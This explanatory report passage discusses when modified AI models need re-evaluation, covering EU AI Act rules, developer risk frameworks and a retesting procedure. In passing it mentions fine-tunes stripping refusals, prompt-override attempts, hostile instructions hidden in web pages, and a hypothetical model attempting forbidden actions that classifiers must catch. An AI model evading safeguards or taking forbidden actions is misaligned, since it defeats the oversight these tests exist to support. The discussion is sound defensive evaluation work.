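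The guidelines could still cover such cases, because they are not binding, the threshold is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly. But the FAQ describes the exceptional circumstances as modifications that exceed one third, so a modifier below that threshold could reasonably assume that the duties don't apply. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will affect systemic risk. This implies that providers should account for smaller modifications in their own risk assessments. For a model with downloadable weights, that would mean testing how easily a small fine-tune removes its refusals.

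In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose adding a second test to the compute threshold. Whoever modifies the model would also carry out consequence scanning, which means reviewing the possible effects of the change to see whether any of them creates or increases a risk. They recommend failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they might happen and how hard they are to detect.

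In one example, a factory connects a language model to its maintenance manuals, but the collection doesn't include recent product changes, so the model gives workers outdated instructions that put them in danger. This change involves no training, so it could never reach a compute threshold, but a review of possible failures could catch it. The drawback of such a review is that two companies could reach different conclusions about the same change, a problem the Commission's compute threshold largely avoids.

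Hacker and Holweg also want the same test to decide who is liable for a defective product, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act would also become a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. To help trace faults, they recommend keeping a copy of the base model. If the copy doesn't produce the harmful output under standard test conditions, the customisation probably caused it. A single comparison would be weak evidence, though, because a model's outputs vary randomly between runs, and the base model might produce the same output once in a thousand runs.

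### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act separately requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in certain products, undergoes a substantial modification. The provider must complete the first assessment before the system goes on the market, to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

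This definition doesn't mention compute. A company can meet it by adding a new prompt or data source, or by using the same system for another purpose. Recital 128 lists a change of operating system as a change that may affect compliance, although engineers would normally consider it an implementation change. If a system keeps learning after release, its weights can change without a new assessment, provided that the provider determined and assessed those changes in advance.

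Pacchiardi and colleagues considered applying this definition to general-purpose models but found it doesn't fit, because such models have no intended purpose. Approving foreseen changes in advance is more promising, but it would depend on the kind of advance guarantee about fine-tuning that they doubt anyone can give soon.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses invented cases to show where the rule for high-risk systems is unclear. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support or input for this work from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could benefit from a narrow definition of "substantial modification". In one case, a retailer buys a system to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds video analysis. Together, these changes are probably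 a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as retraining on the past year's applications, lowering the score needed for the shortlist, or the vendor replacing the underlying language model. The classification depends partly on how broadly the provider defined the system in its first assessment.

In another case, a hospital uses four linked systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The same patient may now fall into a lower risk class and get a less sensitive alarm, although nobody has changed the alarm system. The update on its own probably isn't a substantial modification, but the alarm system may still need new tests because it now receives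 inputs outside the range used to validate it.

CERRE also points out that general-purpose AI systems have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. If a company uses one to filter job applicants by sending it CVs and a carefully written prompt, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the purpose is new, even though the underlying model may be unchanged. The legal position is less clear when staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs, or when an agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

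To make the rule easier to apply, CERRE wants official lists of changes that do and don't count, with worked examples. It groups changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organisation, including human oversight. It wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Many small updates could still add up to a large change, so CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodically checking the combined effect of these updates.

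Under the European Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests after a substantial modification on aspects of the product that the change didn't affect. With a language model, it is hard to know which aspects those are.

These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amendment to the Act has moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Systems already in service on those dates will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so an update could bring an older system under the rules for the first time. For general-purpose models, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

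### Predicting behavioural change from the size of an alteration

Pacchiardi and colleagues look for something between a single compute threshold and a full set of tests. They list several proxy metrics, which are easily measured properties of an alteration that might predict its effect on behaviour. This is their assessment of which metrics apply:

| Alteration | Money and compute | Amount and variety of data | Examples of strength |
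|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Size of the update, number of weights changed |
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | The same, plus features of the teacher model |
| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Strength of unlearning |
| Pruning | Yes | Depends on the method | Strength of pruning |
| Quantisation | No | No | Strength of quantisation |

The last row is wrong for many common methods. GPTQ and AWQ rely on calibration text, so they use data and compute. Even simple rounding takes some computation, and the study mentions compute as a metric that applies to every alteration on the list. But the amounts of data and compute are small, and correcting the table wouldn't make them useful predictors. The number of bits is a better measure of strength, though two methods with the same number of bits can have very different effects.

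The study proposes five steps for finding out whether a metric predicts changes in behaviour:

1. Choose one alteration method and the metrics that describe it.
2. Design experiments that vary those metrics systematically.
3. Apply the alterations to a set of models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If the metrics predict the movement well enough, turn the chosen limit on behavioural change into a limit on the metrics.

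For quantisation, the suggested experiment would store models such as GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B in 8, 6 and 4 bits, with different rounding schemes, and compare their profiles with those of the originals. For example, regulators might allow a total change of 1.0 across the four abilities. If 6-bit versions always changed by less than 0.8 but some 4-bit versions changed by 1.4, regulators could accept 6-bit versions without further capability tests and require tests for 4-bit ones. The researchers recommend concentrating on a few popular methods, such as LoRA fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation.

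This protocol is a sensible way to collect evidence, but its example models are old and small, and a rule based on them might fail for current ones. Identical fine-tuning affected Domingues and colleagues' eight models very differently, and a metric that describes only the alteration can't predict those differences. The protocol also leaves out propensities, as do the capability profiles it relies on.

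### What the developers' own frameworks cover

Large developers also have internal policies on when to assess their models. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) shows OpenAI applying it to Astra. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes its two capability thresholds. A system that reaches High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reaches Critical could create entirely new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

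These thresholds depend on what a system can do, not on how much it has changed. They apply to "covered systems", so a scaffold or tool that raised a system's capability above a threshold should matter as much as new weights would. If a dangerous capability depended on the harness as much as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores did, a test in the weaker harness could wrongly place the system below a threshold.

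The Critical threshold also affects when a model must be tested. If a model can be dangerous while still in development, testing the finished version is too late, and changes during training may require new assessments. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach this threshold for cybersecurity and was strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new data appears, and its framework provides for larger-scale testing to keep up with more frequent model updates. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can ask for more evaluation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

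OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. It publicly summarises how OpenAI assesses systemic risks under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and it also covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

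Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) organises the company's assessments around Risk Reports and sets rules for their scope, timing and external review. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Developers revise these policies often, so anyone who relies on an assessment should note which version it followed.

These are also each company's own policies, so they don't bind a customer who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it. That customer may have no assessment policy.

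### A procedure for deciding what to retest

A tester can apply the Blue Guide's principle of repeating only the affected tests if there is evidence of which tests those are. The following steps suit a developer with access to the model. An API user can follow most of them but will depend on the provider for some details.

**Identifying what changed** means comparing the old and new configurations item by item: weights, adapters, number formats, chips, serving software, tokenizer, chat template, sampling settings, system prompt, tools and safeguards. A product's name and release notes aren't enough, because a vendor may replace the model without changing the name, and an engineer may not think of a faster sampler as a change. The comparison should include other systems that supply inputs, as the hospital example shows. If several things changed at once, the first test should cover them together,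 because people will use the combination. Separate tests are needed only if a problem appears.

Whether a changed model has to be evaluated again depends on what the earlier result requires. Reproducing a published answer word for word may require identical arithmetic. A benchmark average only has to stay within a margin chosen in advance. An estimate of how often a very rare failure occurs requires nearly the same output distribution, because measuring the rate again may take too many answers. If a harmful answer occurs once in 10,000 answers on average, a tester would need about 235,000 answers from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that this rate had doubled.

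The need for a new evaluation also depends on what the earlier one found. A finding that a model can't do something dangerous becomes unreliable when a developer adds tools, knowledge or reasoning time, while a finding that it does a job well is more at risk from compression, a shorter memory or lower reasoning effort. A 4-bit version will usually be no more capable than the original, so a finding that the model lacks some ability will often still hold, unless unlearning removed that ability.

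An earlier evaluation result still holds if every weight is bit-for-bit identical and the rest of the configuration is unchanged. If only the arithmetic has changed, a tester can run both versions on a few dozen prompts and check whether their probabilities differ by much more than they do between repeated runs of the old version. A difference that large suggests a fault. This comparison is less useful when the change is meant to alter the answers, as with a new prompt or a fine-tune, because the tester already expects a difference.

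**A changed model should be retested on any behaviour the change could affect.** This includes behaviour the developer did not mean to change. For example, a model fine-tuned for programming should also be tested on refusals and unrelated conversation, because the training can affect both. An equivalence test can then show whether each result has stayed within its margin.

The table applies the procedure to six changes, assuming that everything else stays the same.

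| Change | What it could affect | Cheap comparison | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Near-tied tokens, or all answers if there is a fault | Probabilities on fixed prompts, against the old chips' own variation | A short quality and refusal test under realistic server load, and the full set if the comparison shows a large difference |
| 4-bit weights | Individual answers, hard tasks, unlearned knowledge | Divergence from the original and number of changed answers | Hard reasoning, long texts, the languages in use, refusals and any unlearning tests |
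| New system prompt | Style, quality, refusals | The same requests with the old and new prompts | The product's main tasks, refusals and attempts to override the prompt |
| Web access | Available knowledge and possible actions | A list of what the model can now read and do | Dangerous tasks with search on, unauthorised actions, and hostile instructions hidden in web pages |
| Small fine-tune | The trained task and unrelated behaviour | Answers to unrelated prompts from both versions | The task, general ability, refusals and other propensities, with the product's own system prompt |
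| Safeguard switched off | What reaches the user or the outside world | Requests that the safeguard used to block | Every test whose result relied on the safeguard |

None of these changes would normally come near the Commission's one-third threshold, and only the fine-tune involves further training. But in a high-risk system, any of them could be a substantial modification if it affected compliance and the provider had not planned for it.

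The table also shows which results can still be used. If a developer switches off an output filter, earlier tests of the model without the filter are still valid. If the system prompt changes, measurements of the model without a system prompt are still valid too, although they may reveal little about the product.

A tester should compare each new version with the last one that went through the full set of tests, not only with the version just before it. Suppose a fully tested model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, and each of five updates lowers this by 0.8 percentage points. If the tester allows a drop of up to one point, every update passes when compared with the version before it. But after the fifth, the model refuses only 95 per cent of harmful requests, so it complies with five times as many as at the start. If the tester compared each version with the original, the second update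 would fail, because the total drop would already be 1.6 points.

### The tested and the released configuration

Evaluators sometimes choose to test a configuration that customers will never have. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous activity and can block it. Switching them off is a good way to find out what the model itself does, and what might happen if the filters failed or an attacker got past them.

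A test of Astra without its classifiers does not show how often users of the released product would see the same behaviour, because the product includes the classifiers. Developers can also alter a model between a pre-release test and its launch. Someone who reports only that "Astra" did something in a test, without saying which version was tested and whether the classifiers were on, leaves out information readers need to judge their own risk. Conversely, a good result with the classifiers on could come entirely from the classifiers, in which case it would not show that a copy without them is safe.

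Predicting how a model will behave with filters from tests run without them requires further evidence. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action in 20 per cent of unfiltered runs, and the filters stop 95 per cent of forbidden actions in a separate test. If the filters work equally well on this model's attempts, 1 per cent of runs will end in a forbidden action. But this model's attempts may be of a kind that the filters tend to miss, so it is safer to run the same tasks again with the filters on.

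Hacker and Holweg recommend a similar division of work between companies. The original developer would test the base model with standard benchmarks, and the customer would test the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. Neither test can replace the other, because the developer doesn't know every use and the customer may not be able to test for dangerous capabilities.

### What an evaluation report should record

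Other people can follow this procedure only if the original report describes the configuration in enough detail. It should include:

- the exact version of the weights, any adapters, and the number formats of the weights, activations and cache
- the type and number of chips, the serving software and its version, the batch settings, and any speed-ups that can alter the output
- the tokenizer, chat template and full system prompt
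- the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort, and the number of attempts at each task
- the harness, tools, internet access, memory, and limits on time or tokens
- which safeguards were on, and whether they could block an answer or only record it
- how much the results varied when the unchanged model took the test again
- the date, the version of any company framework that the assessment followed, and the known differences between the tested and released configurations

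Developers may have good reasons to keep a system prompt or the details of a filter private. They can still publish a version number for each one and state when it changes. An outside reader could then see, for example, that an evaluation used version 12 of the filter and the product now uses version 15, and ask whether anyone has repeated the tests.
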